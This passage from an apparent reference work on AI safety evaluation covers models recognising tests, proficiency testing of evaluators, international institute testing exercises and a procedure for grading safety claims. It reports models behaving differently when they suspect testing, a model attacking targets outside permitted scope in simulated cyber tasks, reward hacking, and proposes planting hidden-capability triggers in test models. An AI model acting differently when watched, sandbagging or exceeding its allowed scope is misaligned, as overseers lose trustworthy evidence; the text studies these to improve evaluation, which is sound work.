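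The 99.6% is still informative. Even if all the errors fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, accuracy in those samples would be about 99%, assuming every sample counts equally. So GPT-5.5 did not underperform in those samples, though it may have suspected a test without writing so.

Newer models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests at the second-highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for the work and concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The awareness rates include only what a model writes down, and Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than its predecessor, which leaves evaluators less to read.

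Other companies' models have the same problem. The May 2026 entry for Meta's Muse Spark on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports the highest rate of awareness of being tested that Apollo had seen. In 2025, Apollo could not rule out that such awareness partly explained the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic still considered its safety assessment sound, but took the finding as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

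Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated cyber challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 samples. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI does not yet know how much this belief affected Astra's actions.

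Repeated tests can provide only limited evidence of safety if some unsafe models recognize all of them. Suppose 10% of unsafe models would recognize every test of a certain kind and behave well in it. Then the likelihood ratio of any series of passes on such tests, however long, cannot exceed 1/0.10, or 10. A reader who starts at odds of 4 to 1 that a model is safe cannot get beyond 40 to 1, or about 98%, from these tests. In the earlier example, two fully independent passes were enough to reach that level.

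To get past this ceiling, an assessor needs evidence from tasks that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did. Tasks that began as real work probably give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would, though the simulation may still contain some.

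### Is varied evidence always better?

Independent confirmation rests on what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, results from independent sources support a hypothesis more than the same number of results from one source. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* gives counterexamples to this thesis.

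In their model, a source is either perfectly reliable or produces its results at random. Imagine assessors who each have a 20% chance of being competent. A competent assessor is always right, while a worthless one passes 20% of models at random, whether they are safe or not. The reader starts out 80% confident that the model is safe:

| | Two passes from one assessor | One pass from each of two assessors |
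|---|---|---|
| Probability if the model is safe | 23.2% | 13.0% |
| Probability if the model is unsafe | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Reader's confidence afterwards | 96.7% | 95.3% |

Two passes from a single assessor provide more support than one pass from each of two assessors. A worthless assessor would pass the same model twice only 4% of the time, so two passes suggest that the assessor is competent, and a competent assessor's passes are always right. Passes from two different assessors are weaker evidence that either is competent.

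This counterexample depends on passes being rare. Let *r* be the chance that an assessor is competent and *a* the rate at which a worthless one passes models. The likelihood ratio for two passes is 1 + *r*/((1 − *r*)*a*²) if they come from one assessor and (1 + *r*/((1 − *r*)*a*))² if they come from two. The first is larger only when *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*, the chance that a safe model passes a test, is below one half. Here it is 36%. Most safety tests are supposed to pass safe models, so the counterexample will seldom apply to them.

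Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. Larkfield's harness, for example, loses the passwords on every run. If a worthless assessor always gives a particular model the same result, one pass raises the reader's confidence from 80% to 90%, and a second pass from the same assessor adds nothing. One pass from each of two assessors still raises it to 95.3%, so the variety-of-evidence thesis holds again. Claveau's model suits faults in a harness or a task better than Bovens and Hartmann's, which suits random errors.

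But Claveau's defense does not always hold when sources are only partly independent, as most real assessors are. Suppose two assessors trained together, so either both are competent or neither is, but their errors are unrelated if they are incompetent. Their agreement is then a sign of competence, as two passes from the single random assessor were, and it can be worth more than agreement between assessors who trained separately. In extensions of Claveau's model, the thesis can fail even when the sources are most probably reliable.

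*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models also assume an unreliable source provides no information at all. Real tests are seldom that uninformative. For example, Larkfield's harness would still expose a model that could take over the network without its old notes.

Even where the thesis holds, it applies only to comparisons between sources of equal quality. Suppose an outside body runs a test that shares nothing with the developer's but is so easy that 90% of unsafe models pass. In the 1,000-model example, passing it would raise confidence only from 92.7% to 93.0%. If a rerun in a second environment stopped 40% of the remaining unsafe models, passing it would raise confidence to 95.3%, even though the rerun used the developer's tasks and grader.

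## How proficiency testing checks the testers

An outside test adds little if the outsider is bad at testing. Chemists can check for this directly by sending samples of water with a known lead content to 50 laboratories and comparing their answers with the right one. This is called *proficiency testing*. Unlike the three tiers of confirmation, which check a result, it checks the tester. ISO (2022) defines it as evaluating participants "against pre-established criteria by means of interlaboratory comparisons".

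Two standards govern proficiency testing. ISO/IEC 17043 (second edition, May 2023) sets requirements for *providers*, the organizations that run the tests. ISO 13528 covers the statistics, and its 2022 edition makes only minor changes to the previous one, ISO (2015). According to *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2026), a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, the general standard for testing laboratories requires them to take part in proficiency testing or another kind of comparison with other laboratories. AI evaluation has no comparable requirement.

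### One round, step by step

1. The provider prepares the item. Every portion has to be the same, and none may change in transit or during the test. Otherwise a difference between two laboratories could come from their samples.
2. The provider determines the *assigned value*, which serves as the right answer, and estimates its uncertainty.
3. The participants measure the item separately and do not compare answers before they report. A laboratory that copied its neighbor's answer would get a score for its neighbor's work.
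4. The provider scores the results and reports them to everyone who took part.
5. Laboratories with bad scores look for the cause and correct it. A later round, with a new item, shows whether the correction worked.

*Statistical Assessment of the Laboratory Performance Achieved in Charpy Impact and Tensile Testing Scenarios* (Hasan, Hegedűs and Kosztyán, 2026) describes a small scheme in which six laboratories tested steel. One of the tests pulls a specimen until it breaks, so each laboratory needs its own piece, and the provider has to check that the pieces are alike. AI evaluators avoid this problem because every copy of a checkpoint is identical, but keeping the model stable is harder for them. If participants reach the model through a company's servers, the company may change something between one participant's test and the next, so a provider would do better to send out the model's files.

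The second step is the hardest. ISO lists five sources for an assigned value:

- the recipe, if the provider mixed a known amount of a substance into a clean material
- the certificate of a reference material
- a measurement by one laboratory with a reference method
- the consensus of a group of expert laboratories
- the consensus of the participants

A value calculated from the recipe doesn't depend on anyone's measurement of the finished item. Using the participants' consensus costs nothing extra, but if most of them use the same faulty method, the consensus will have the same bias, and its calculated uncertainty won't reflect that bias.

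An ISO example shows that a laboratory can pass a test based on participants' consensus without detecting anything. A provider prepares a water sample with 4.0 micrograms per liter of a regulated substance. The participants' average is 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If every result within three standard deviations of that average is acceptable, a laboratory that finds none of the substance passes. The scheme therefore adds a rule that any laboratory reporting less than a tenth of the amount added fails. This rule is possible only because the provider knows how much it added. If a group of AI evaluators all elicited a model weakly, their consensus would also be low, and an evaluator who found no dangerous ability at all might look competent by comparison.

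### Two ways to score a result

The most common score is the *z* score:

*z* = (*x* − *a*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *a* is the assigned value, and *σ* is the standard deviation that the provider expects of competent laboratories. A score from −2 to 2 is acceptable. If the score is 3 or more in either direction, the laboratory should take corrective action. Scores between these limits are warnings. If competent laboratories' results follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, about 5% of their scores will fall outside ±2 by chance and 0.3% outside ±3. In the steel scheme, *σ* for tensile strength was 8.2, so a result 20 units above the assigned value would get a *z* score of 2.4, which is a warning.

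The meaning of a score depends on how the provider sets *σ*. If the provider bases *σ* on what customers need, an acceptable score means that the laboratory is good enough for those customers. If the provider instead calculates *σ* from the participants' own results, a round in which everyone does badly will have a large *σ*, and most participants will still pass.

The *z* score also ignores how precise the laboratory claims to be. The *E*ₙ score takes this into account:

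*E*ₙ = (*x* − *a*) / √(*U*ₓ² + *U*ₐ²)

*U*ₓ and *U*ₐ are the *expanded uncertainties* of the result and the assigned value. These are margins, usually twice the standard error, that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A score between −1 and 1 means the result agrees with the assigned value within the claimed margins.

A laboratory can get a good *E*ₙ score by stating a large uncertainty. If the assigned value is 96 ± 1, a result of 80 ± 20 scores −0.8 and passes, though few customers could use it. A bad score can mean that the measurement is wrong or that the stated uncertainty is too small.

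Both scores treat high and low results alike. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a result that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, so an AI scheme would have good reason to be stricter about low results. ISO lets providers adjust the limits when a symmetric range would include results unfit for their purpose.

### Samples that do not look like tests

A laboratory that recognizes a proficiency sample can give it to its best chemist, measure it three times and recheck the arithmetic. The score will then reflect the laboratory's best work rather than the ordinary work its customers get.

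Blind samples avoid this problem because they look like a customer's. In a well-known example published by the US Centers for Disease Control in 1985, drug-testing laboratories did worse on blind samples than on samples they knew were tests. A good record in an open scheme may therefore be weak evidence that a laboratory's routine results are good.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center made blind samples routine. The center uses them in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints, in addition to the annual proficiency tests it needs for accreditation. It first studied how evidence normally reaches each section, so that the false cases would resemble real ones. Blind samples test the whole process, including how staff receive and record evidence,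 not just the analyst's work.

AI evaluators would be harder to deceive because few companies make frontier models, access takes time to negotiate, and an experienced evaluator might well recognize a familiar model under a false name. Testing parts of their work blind would be easier. A client could add transcripts known to contain cheating to those that the evaluator's staff review, or leave a known fault in one of the tasks. The planted item may also have to deceive the model, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently.

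### Three institutes and one model

Governments have run several exercises for AI evaluators that resemble proficiency testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, here "the Network", began in November 2024 with ten members, among them the UK, the US, Singapore, Japan and the European Union. In its pilot exercise, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test in which some questions have no answer:

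| Institute | Arithmetic | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first arithmetic score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both prompts included the same eight worked examples. The three institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had extracted the model's final answers differently and had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

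A *z* score based on the three original results would have missed this error. Their average is 93.7 and their standard deviation is 3.4, which gives Singapore a *z* score of −1.1. No participant in a group of three can score beyond ±1.15 this way, however wrong its result is, because an extreme result also increases the standard deviation. ISO also allows scores based on the median and a related measure of spread, but that gives Singapore −2.1, which is barely a warning. If the institutes had had a reliable assigned value of 96 and had set *σ* at 1.5 points beforehand, Singapore would have scored −4.1.

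The British and American scores are 1.6 points apart. *E*ₙ normally compares a participant with a reference value, and neither institute was a reference, but the formula can still show whether the two results agree within their margins. If the margins are expanded uncertainties, then

*E*ₙ = 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

which is clear disagreement. If they are standard errors, each has to be doubled, and *E*ₙ is about 1.0, right at the limit. The Network does not specify which they are.

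The published margins are probably standard errors. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If each institute ran every problem once, the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives 0.61 for the UK and 0.51 for the US, which closely match the published margins.

Even so, an *E*ₙ of 1.0 probably makes the two results look more compatible than they are. Both institutes used the same problems, so much of the uncertainty from the choice of problems cancels out when their scores are compared. The UK counted about 69 wrong answers and the US about 47. If the two sets of wrong answers had no problems in common, the gap would be just at the usual limit of statistical significance. Any overlap makes chance a less likely explanation, and there was probably a lot, because the same model answered the same problems. The gap may come from the UK's prompt, which apparently used different worked examples.

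### Why agreement after debugging is worth less

Singapore's first score was useful because it could differ from the others, and the difference exposed a fault. Its second score came after the institutes had read each other's code and knew which figure to expect. If the first correction had raised the score only to 93, they would probably have kept looking for faults, but at 96.2 they had a reason to stop.

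The close match between 96.2 and 96.4 therefore mainly shows that Singapore's code now works much like the American code. If the answer key contains mistakes, or if Llama's training data included the problems, both scores include the same error. The correction may well have been right, because code that rejects correct answers is faulty whatever score another institute gets. But the evidence for the correction is in the transcripts, not in the agreement between the scores.

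In a proficiency test, the first score would stand. ISO lets a provider correct obvious blunders, such as results in the wrong units, only under an approved policy. A laboratory that has fixed its method can then test a new item to show that the method works. Singapore could have done the same by running its corrected code on another arithmetic test and reporting the score before seeing anyone else's.

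The reading-comprehension scores differ instead because the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The UK and Singapore gave it basic instructions, the UK with no examples and Singapore with four. The US told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, which gives an *E*ₙ of about 19 or 9, depending on what the margins are.

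Such a score would normally suggest a serious mistake, but each of the three institutes may have measured correctly. They measured different quantities because each gave the model a different prompt. ISO advises providers to consider separate assigned values when participants use different methods. The American score is the best of the three for a claim about the most a model can do, provided the US refined its prompt on different questions from those it scored. The report doesn't say whether it did.

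### The exercises of 2025

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise, which tested the safety of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, AI graders marked the responses, and reviewers from the member institutes checked them. The reviewers disagreed with the AI graders' marks in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

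Australia and Japan also reran the Mandarin Chinese and Japanese tests in a second computing environment to see how much the environment mattered, but the Network's summary doesn't give the scores from these reruns. In the cybersecurity part, the UK ran all the tests, and other members helped analyze the logs.

This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software for the cyber tests from the start, and they found that this saved a lot of work. That helps with studying a model, but it makes the exercise less useful for checking evaluators. When one institute runs every test, the exercise doesn't show how well the others would have run them.

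In the third exercise, later in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. Seah and colleagues report that one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore again ran the main tests. After feedback from the previous exercise, it kept the AI graders' verdicts on a separate sheet so they would not influence the human reviewers, the same precaution as having laboratories measure separately.

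Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient than the reviewers. The human verdict served as the assigned value, but it was itself quite uncertain. Reviewers interpreted some tasks differently, for example disagreeing on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some also marked unclear cases "not applicable" more readily than others. Summary figures vary too, with the Canadian chapter giving one model's pass rate in English as 57.1% and the French chapter giving 60% without explaining the difference.

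The other part of the exercise used two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and InterCode. The UK, the EU and Australia ran the same baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and then each varied different conditions. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely increased the number of successes. Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect, partly because the agents found simple ways to work without it. The institutes repeated each task ten times, which was more than they needed to estimate the average.

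Some of the items were faulty. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another item required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such environment problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. More capable models could probably have worked around many of these faults, but a proficiency-testing provider would have to remove them before sending out the items.

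The report on the exercise contains a mistake of its own. In its analysis, high temperatures hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, but its list of key findings swaps the two models. ISO notes that blunders such as switching the results for two items occur in most rounds of proficiency testing.

By Eurachem's classification, the 2025 exercises were closer to *method performance studies* than to proficiency tests. In a method performance study, all participants use the same procedure, often a new one, to find out whether it works, and the report may not include a verdict on any of them. The pilot was more like a proficiency test because three institutes measured the same thing and published their scores side by side. The Network had good reason to start with methods, since nobody can fairly grade evaluators on tasks that don't work. But a company or regulator that wants to choose an evaluator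 learns little from an institute's participation.

### The 2026 guidance and what it leaves out

The Network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable but have not settled how much information evaluators should share. In July 2026, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* set out best practices for outside evaluators.

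The guide covers tests that a computer can grade, mainly tests of capability, and it assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test. Much of what safety claims depend on is outside its scope:

| Left out | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent evaluations | Whether a model can take over a simulated company network |
| Tests of safeguards | Whether experts can find a universal jailbreak |
| Propensity evaluations | Whether a model deliberately underperforms |
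| Expert assessment | Whether a model does specialized work at a professional level |
| Human uplift studies | Whether a model helps people more than an internet search does |
| Building new tests | How to design a network like AISI's Zero Energy |
| Interpreting results | Whether a score puts a model below a danger threshold |

The guide also excludes the emerging field of open-world evaluations. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for details. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first.

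The advice is sound within this scope. Evaluators should check AI graders against human marks and record every setting they try. They should also divide a test's questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for improving the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

Because a company's servers may run a degraded version of a model, the guide recommends that evaluators check that their results on the exploratory questions are broadly consistent with published scores, such as the developer's, and investigate large differences. Following this recommendation could weaken an evaluator's independence. The guide suggests using only two to five exploratory questions, which can detect little more than gross faults. If a fault lowered a model's success rate from 90% to 70%, the model would still get at least four of five questions right 53% of the time.

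The check also shows the evaluator the developer's answer. Evaluators could avoid this by checking the servers with an unrelated test. They would then learn whether the model was running properly without learning what score to expect on the main test.

The guide does not suggest that evaluators test each other with items whose answers a provider knows.

### What an AI scheme could send out

No standard prescribes items for such a scheme, so the following list is a proposal:

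| Item | What the provider knows | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to fail cyber tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase | How well the model does with the phrase | Elicitation |
| A model trained to misbehave in particular circumstances | The circumstances | The search for bad behavior |
| A safeguard with a deliberate gap | The gap | Attacks on safeguards |
| A test with planted faults, such as a dead server | The faults | Quality control |
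| A set of transcripts, some with staged cheating | Which ones contain it | Grading |
| A similar item with nothing planted in it | That there is nothing to find | False alarms |

The last row is essential. Without clean items, an evaluator who reported a hidden ability in every model would get a perfect score.

Suppose a provider trains a model to hide its skill at cyber tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, and the model scores 60 with the phrase. Participants don't know the phrase and have to recover as much of the ability as they can with better prompts, a better harness or further training. If the provider sets *σ* at 4 points, an evaluator who gets 48 has a *z* score of −3 and needs to find out why. The evaluator might have failed to unlock the ability, or might have unlocked it but lost points through a weak harness, as Larkfield's method does. Comparing scores with the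 assigned value of 60 could reveal the second problem even if every participant used the same weak harness.

This assigned value is less certain than one calculated from a chemist's recipe. The provider knows that it planted the phrase, but it still has to measure how well the unlocked model performs, and weak elicitation can lower that score too. A provider would need to use several strong harnesses and treat the best result as a lower bound. Planted faults and staged cheating don't have this problem because the provider can check findings against its own list of what it planted or staged.

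Planted items may also be too easy to detect. ISO warns that a pure substance added to a natural material is often easier to extract than the same substance when it occurs there naturally. Similarly, a behavior that a provider trains into a model in a few days may be cruder and easier to detect than one that emerges in ordinary training. Providers could include natural cases as well, such as the reward hacking that human reviewers have already identified in METR's runs of GPT-5.4. They would have to conceal where such transcripts came from, since ISO notes that participants may recognize a well-known reference material.

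Secrecy also limits how often a provider can use an item. Once participants have discussed a round, its secret phrase and list of faults can't be reused, so the provider has to make new ones. Transcripts and planted faults are fairly easy to replace, but a realistic company network such as AISI's Zero Energy is harder to replace.

### The objection that there is no true value

A skeptic could object that nobody knows the true probability that a frontier model will deceive its operators, so an evaluator's answer can't be compared with a correct one.

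Proficiency testing requires a known value only for the item that the provider sends out, not for the customer's sample. Customers pay to have their water tested for lead because nobody knows its true lead content. It is harder to tell whether a tester who does well on the provider's item will also do well on the customer's sample. Two bottles of water are much alike, but a small open model with a planted behavior may differ from a frontier model in ways that affect how hard the behavior is to find.

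Failures on planted items are more informative than successes, because an evaluator who finds every planted ability may still miss a subtler one. If an evaluator can't find an ability in a model that certainly has it, their report that another model lacks it isn't credible.

Success in a proficiency test is still some evidence of an evaluator's skill, and a scheme could measure how much. Planted models would add to the small supply of models known to be unsafe. If an evaluator catches ten out of ten, their true miss rate for such models is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. If they also pass 95% of clean models, a clean model is at least 3.7 times as likely to pass as an unsafe model of that kind (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.26).

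A scheme could also measure whether two evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose each examines the same 20 planted models and misses six. If their errors are unrelated, they should share about two misses. An overlap of five or six would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so it would be strong evidence that the evaluators share a weakness.

Proficiency testing cannot check some claims. To plant a tendency to scheme, the provider has to guess what scheming would look like, and evaluators who share that guess will do well even if it is wrong. Test items also cannot establish whether a given level of skill is too dangerous to release, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

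## How assessors should grade the evidence for a safety claim

An assessor rarely has a single result to judge. The evidence for one safety claim may include the developer's own runs, an outside firm's rerun, an independent test and a few hundred pages of documents, and these may conflict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on what outside assessments should cover, which protocols they should follow, or how to disclose the results and act on them.

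This reference proposes an eight-step procedure for deciding how much the evidence for a safety claim supports. It is a recommendation, not an existing standard, and no assessor has tried it yet. It grades the evidence for one claim at a time, whereas the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grade the depth of an audit. Many of its ideas come from two earlier schemes, one for medical evidence and one for AI research papers.

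### How medicine rates evidence down

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and more than 100 organizations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how reviewers at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, apply it.

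Reviewers give each outcome one of four ratings: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies usually starts at low, because the patients who got a treatment may have differed from the others to begin with. Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem. They normally lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. All five have counterparts in AI testing:

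| Problem | In medicine | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The people who judge the outcome know who got the treatment | The harness deletes the model's notes |
| Inconsistency | Trials find very different effects, and nobody can explain why | Two evaluators get different scores, and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The question is about children, but the trials enrolled adults | The claim is about defended networks, but the test network had no defenders |
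| Imprecision | The trials had few patients | The model made ten attempts |
| Publication bias | Researchers did not publish unfavorable trials | The developer did not report some runs |

Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance when an effect is very large. They have to justify every change, and ideally two people rate the evidence separately before they agree on a final rating.

One of the handbook's examples is a review of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots gets a high rating, but the evidence that they reduce swelling gets a low one because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the people using it knew who wore stockings. The claims in a system card can likewise deserve different grades, even when they come from the same team.

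GRADE's treatment of agreement does not transfer well to AI. Reviewers lower a rating when trial results disagree and leave it unchanged when the results agree, which is reasonable if the trials had different patients and staff. But two AI tests may agree because both used the same broken harness, so an assessor has to find out what the tests share before giving any credit for agreement.

### When nobody can review the evidence

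The second scheme concerns secrecy. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sort the evidence behind each safety claim into three disclosure tiers:

- *Public.* Anyone can get the prompts, code, scoring rules and version identifiers needed to rerun the test. The claim has full ordinary support.
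- *Controlled.* Publication would be risky, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material instead. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- *Restricted.* Not even a confidential panel can examine the material. Authors may mention the result as context, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call this weakening of a claim "right-scaling". In their invented example of controlled review, a developer uses a test of 2,400 prompts to claim that its model gives too little help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to cross a danger threshold. The panel accepts the claim within its stated scope but adds three caveats. The AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the model was tested without an agent harness, and nobody checked whether it recognized the test.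 If the 8% holds for the whole set, about 190 grades are in dispute, which could change the result for a model close to the threshold.

Disclosure lets outsiders check a claim but does not itself confirm it. If Larkfield published all the material for its network test, its claim would qualify for the public tier, even though its harness deletes the model's passwords. But an outsider who read the code might then find the fault.

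### The eight steps

1. Restate the claim with its system, configuration and conditions.
2. List each piece of evidence, including any runs that the developer discarded.
3. Record which elements each piece shares with the original test.
4. Assign each piece a tier of confirmation by its most consequential shared element, not by the number of reruns.
5. Check whether the results agree, given their stated uncertainty.
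6. Judge validity, elicitation and the testers' demonstrated competence separately from the tier.
7. Limit the wording of the claim to what the grade supports.
8. Say what change would void the grade.

The grade consists of the tier and the three judgments from step 6. These stay separate because, in a single combined number, a high tier could make up for a bad test.

### Larkfield's claim, step by step

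Larkfield claims its model is below the company's danger threshold for autonomous cyberattacks because the model failed ten times to take over a simulated network. Suppose Larkfield repeats the test, and the model fails another ten times. An outside firm runs Larkfield's code on its own machines, and the model fails ten times there too. Then a government institute builds its own network and harness and allows 50 million tokens per attempt instead of Larkfield's 10 million. The model takes over this network in four of ten attempts.

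**Step 1: the claim.** Larkfield's wording leaves out the version of the model, the budget and the kind of network. After asking what the threshold is supposed to prevent, the assessor restates the claim:

> With its safeguards off and no human help, checkpoint 7 takes over a small, undefended company network in fewer than 10% of attempts, using any harness a capable attacker could build and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

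The assessor should write this before seeing the new results, so that the results can't influence where the limits go.

Developers often leave terms in their safety claims undefined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

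The checkpoint also needs an exact identifier. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an arbitrary code for each version would be enough and would reveal nothing about how the model works.

Step 2 covers the evidence, which consists of four results: Larkfield's original test, its own rerun, the outside firm's run and the institute's test. The assessor records the number of attempts, the budget and the outcome for each, and asks Larkfield about any runs it left out.

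The assessor also needs to know what each record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way of grading audits of AI agents and warn that a genuine record can still be incomplete. In their example, a company that monitors web addresses excluded 82 of them because its software may have saved only part of the page. A digital signature would prove that nobody had altered such a record, but readers might still think it showed the whole page. A test log that stops when the disk fills up has the same defect.

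**Step 3: the shared elements.** The assessor compares each later result with Larkfield's original test:

| Element | Self-rerun | Outside firm's run | Institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | shared | shared | different |
| Harness | shared | shared | different |
| Grader | shared | shared | different |
| Token budget | shared | shared | different |
| Machines | shared | different | different |
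| Operator | shared | different | different |
| Paymaster | shared | shared | different |
| Checkpoint | shared | shared | shared |

If nobody can tell whether two tests share an element, the assessor treats it as shared. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a similar rule, "unknown is not independent". They cap the score for technical independence at 1 out of 3 when an auditor or the audited company won't disclose what its AI system consists of.

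**Step 4: the tier.** For each shared element, the assessor asks whether it could have made the model fail even if the claim were false. The most consequential shared element is the one most likely to have done so, and it determines the tier:

| Tier | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Self-rerun | The company's own staff repeat the test with the same code and machines |
| Second-environment rerun | Something important has changed, but a shared element could still have hidden the danger |
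| Independent confirmation | A separate body used its own method, and no shared element is likely to have hidden the danger |

The outside firm's result is a second-environment rerun because the firm used Larkfield's tasks and harness. More runs of the same kind, even by many other firms, would not change that. The institute's test qualifies as independent confirmation because it shares only the checkpoint with Larkfield's test, which is unavoidable when testing the same model. A completely new test designed by Larkfield's staff would count as a second-environment rerun at most, since Larkfield would still control which results became public.

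When two tests support a claim that a model does not misbehave, the most important factor they share may be the model's ability to recognize tests. If the model could have recognized both, the second does not independently confirm the first, even if its tasks are new.

The rule is a version of the weakest-link principle that Ghanem and Al-Bander use. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The lowest of the three scores becomes the grade. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor runs the company's own model on the company's self-reported logs, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also bases the overall rating on the worst-rated stage of a system's life cycle, and reserves the lowest rating for cases where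 assessors did not get enough access.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge a weakness in taking the minimum of unlike scores. Splitting one level of one scale into two will change the grades of some audits even though the audits themselves are the same. The procedure proposed here therefore applies the weakest-link principle only to shared elements. Two assessors may still disagree about which element is the most consequential, so they should decide separately and write down their reasons, as reviewers do in GRADE.

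**Step 5: agreement.** Larkfield's model has now failed all 30 attempts at Larkfield's test. At the usual 95% confidence level, its success rate on that test is below 9.5%, just under the claim's 10% limit. Someone who only counted attempts would conclude that Larkfield had proved its claim.

But the institute's four successes in ten attempts imply a success rate of at least 15% on its own test, at the same confidence level. If the model were equally likely to succeed on both tests, all four successes would fall among the institute's ten attempts only about 0.2% of the time, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

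The institute then tries its harness on Larkfield's network. The model gets past step nine and stops at step ten, where the server doesn't respond. Larkfield's logs show the passwords disappearing from the model's notes. One extra experiment and some reading have explained all 30 failures.

When two results seem to agree, the assessor should also ask how large a disagreement the tests could have detected. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government institutes, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 from another model doesn't clearly show that the second model is better. By the same reasoning, scores of 83 and 87 from two evaluators don't show that their methods agree closely. When scores have stated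 margins of uncertainty, assessors can use the *E*ₙ score from proficiency testing to compare them.

**Step 6** is to record the test's quality separately from its independence, because a fully independent test can still be bad. Similarly, *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, gives a strong safeguard a high rating even if raters know it only from its documentation, and lists a low evidence level next to that rating.

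*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two parts of validity. *Internal validity* means the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. *External validity* means evaluators can also learn something from the result about the world outside the test. Larkfield's test lacks internal validity because of the dead server and the lost passwords. The institute's test is internally valid if the staff read the transcripts of the four successes and found no leaked password or other shortcut. Its external validity is limited to small networks without defenders, but the claim is about such networks.

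For Larkfield's model, the assessor might record:

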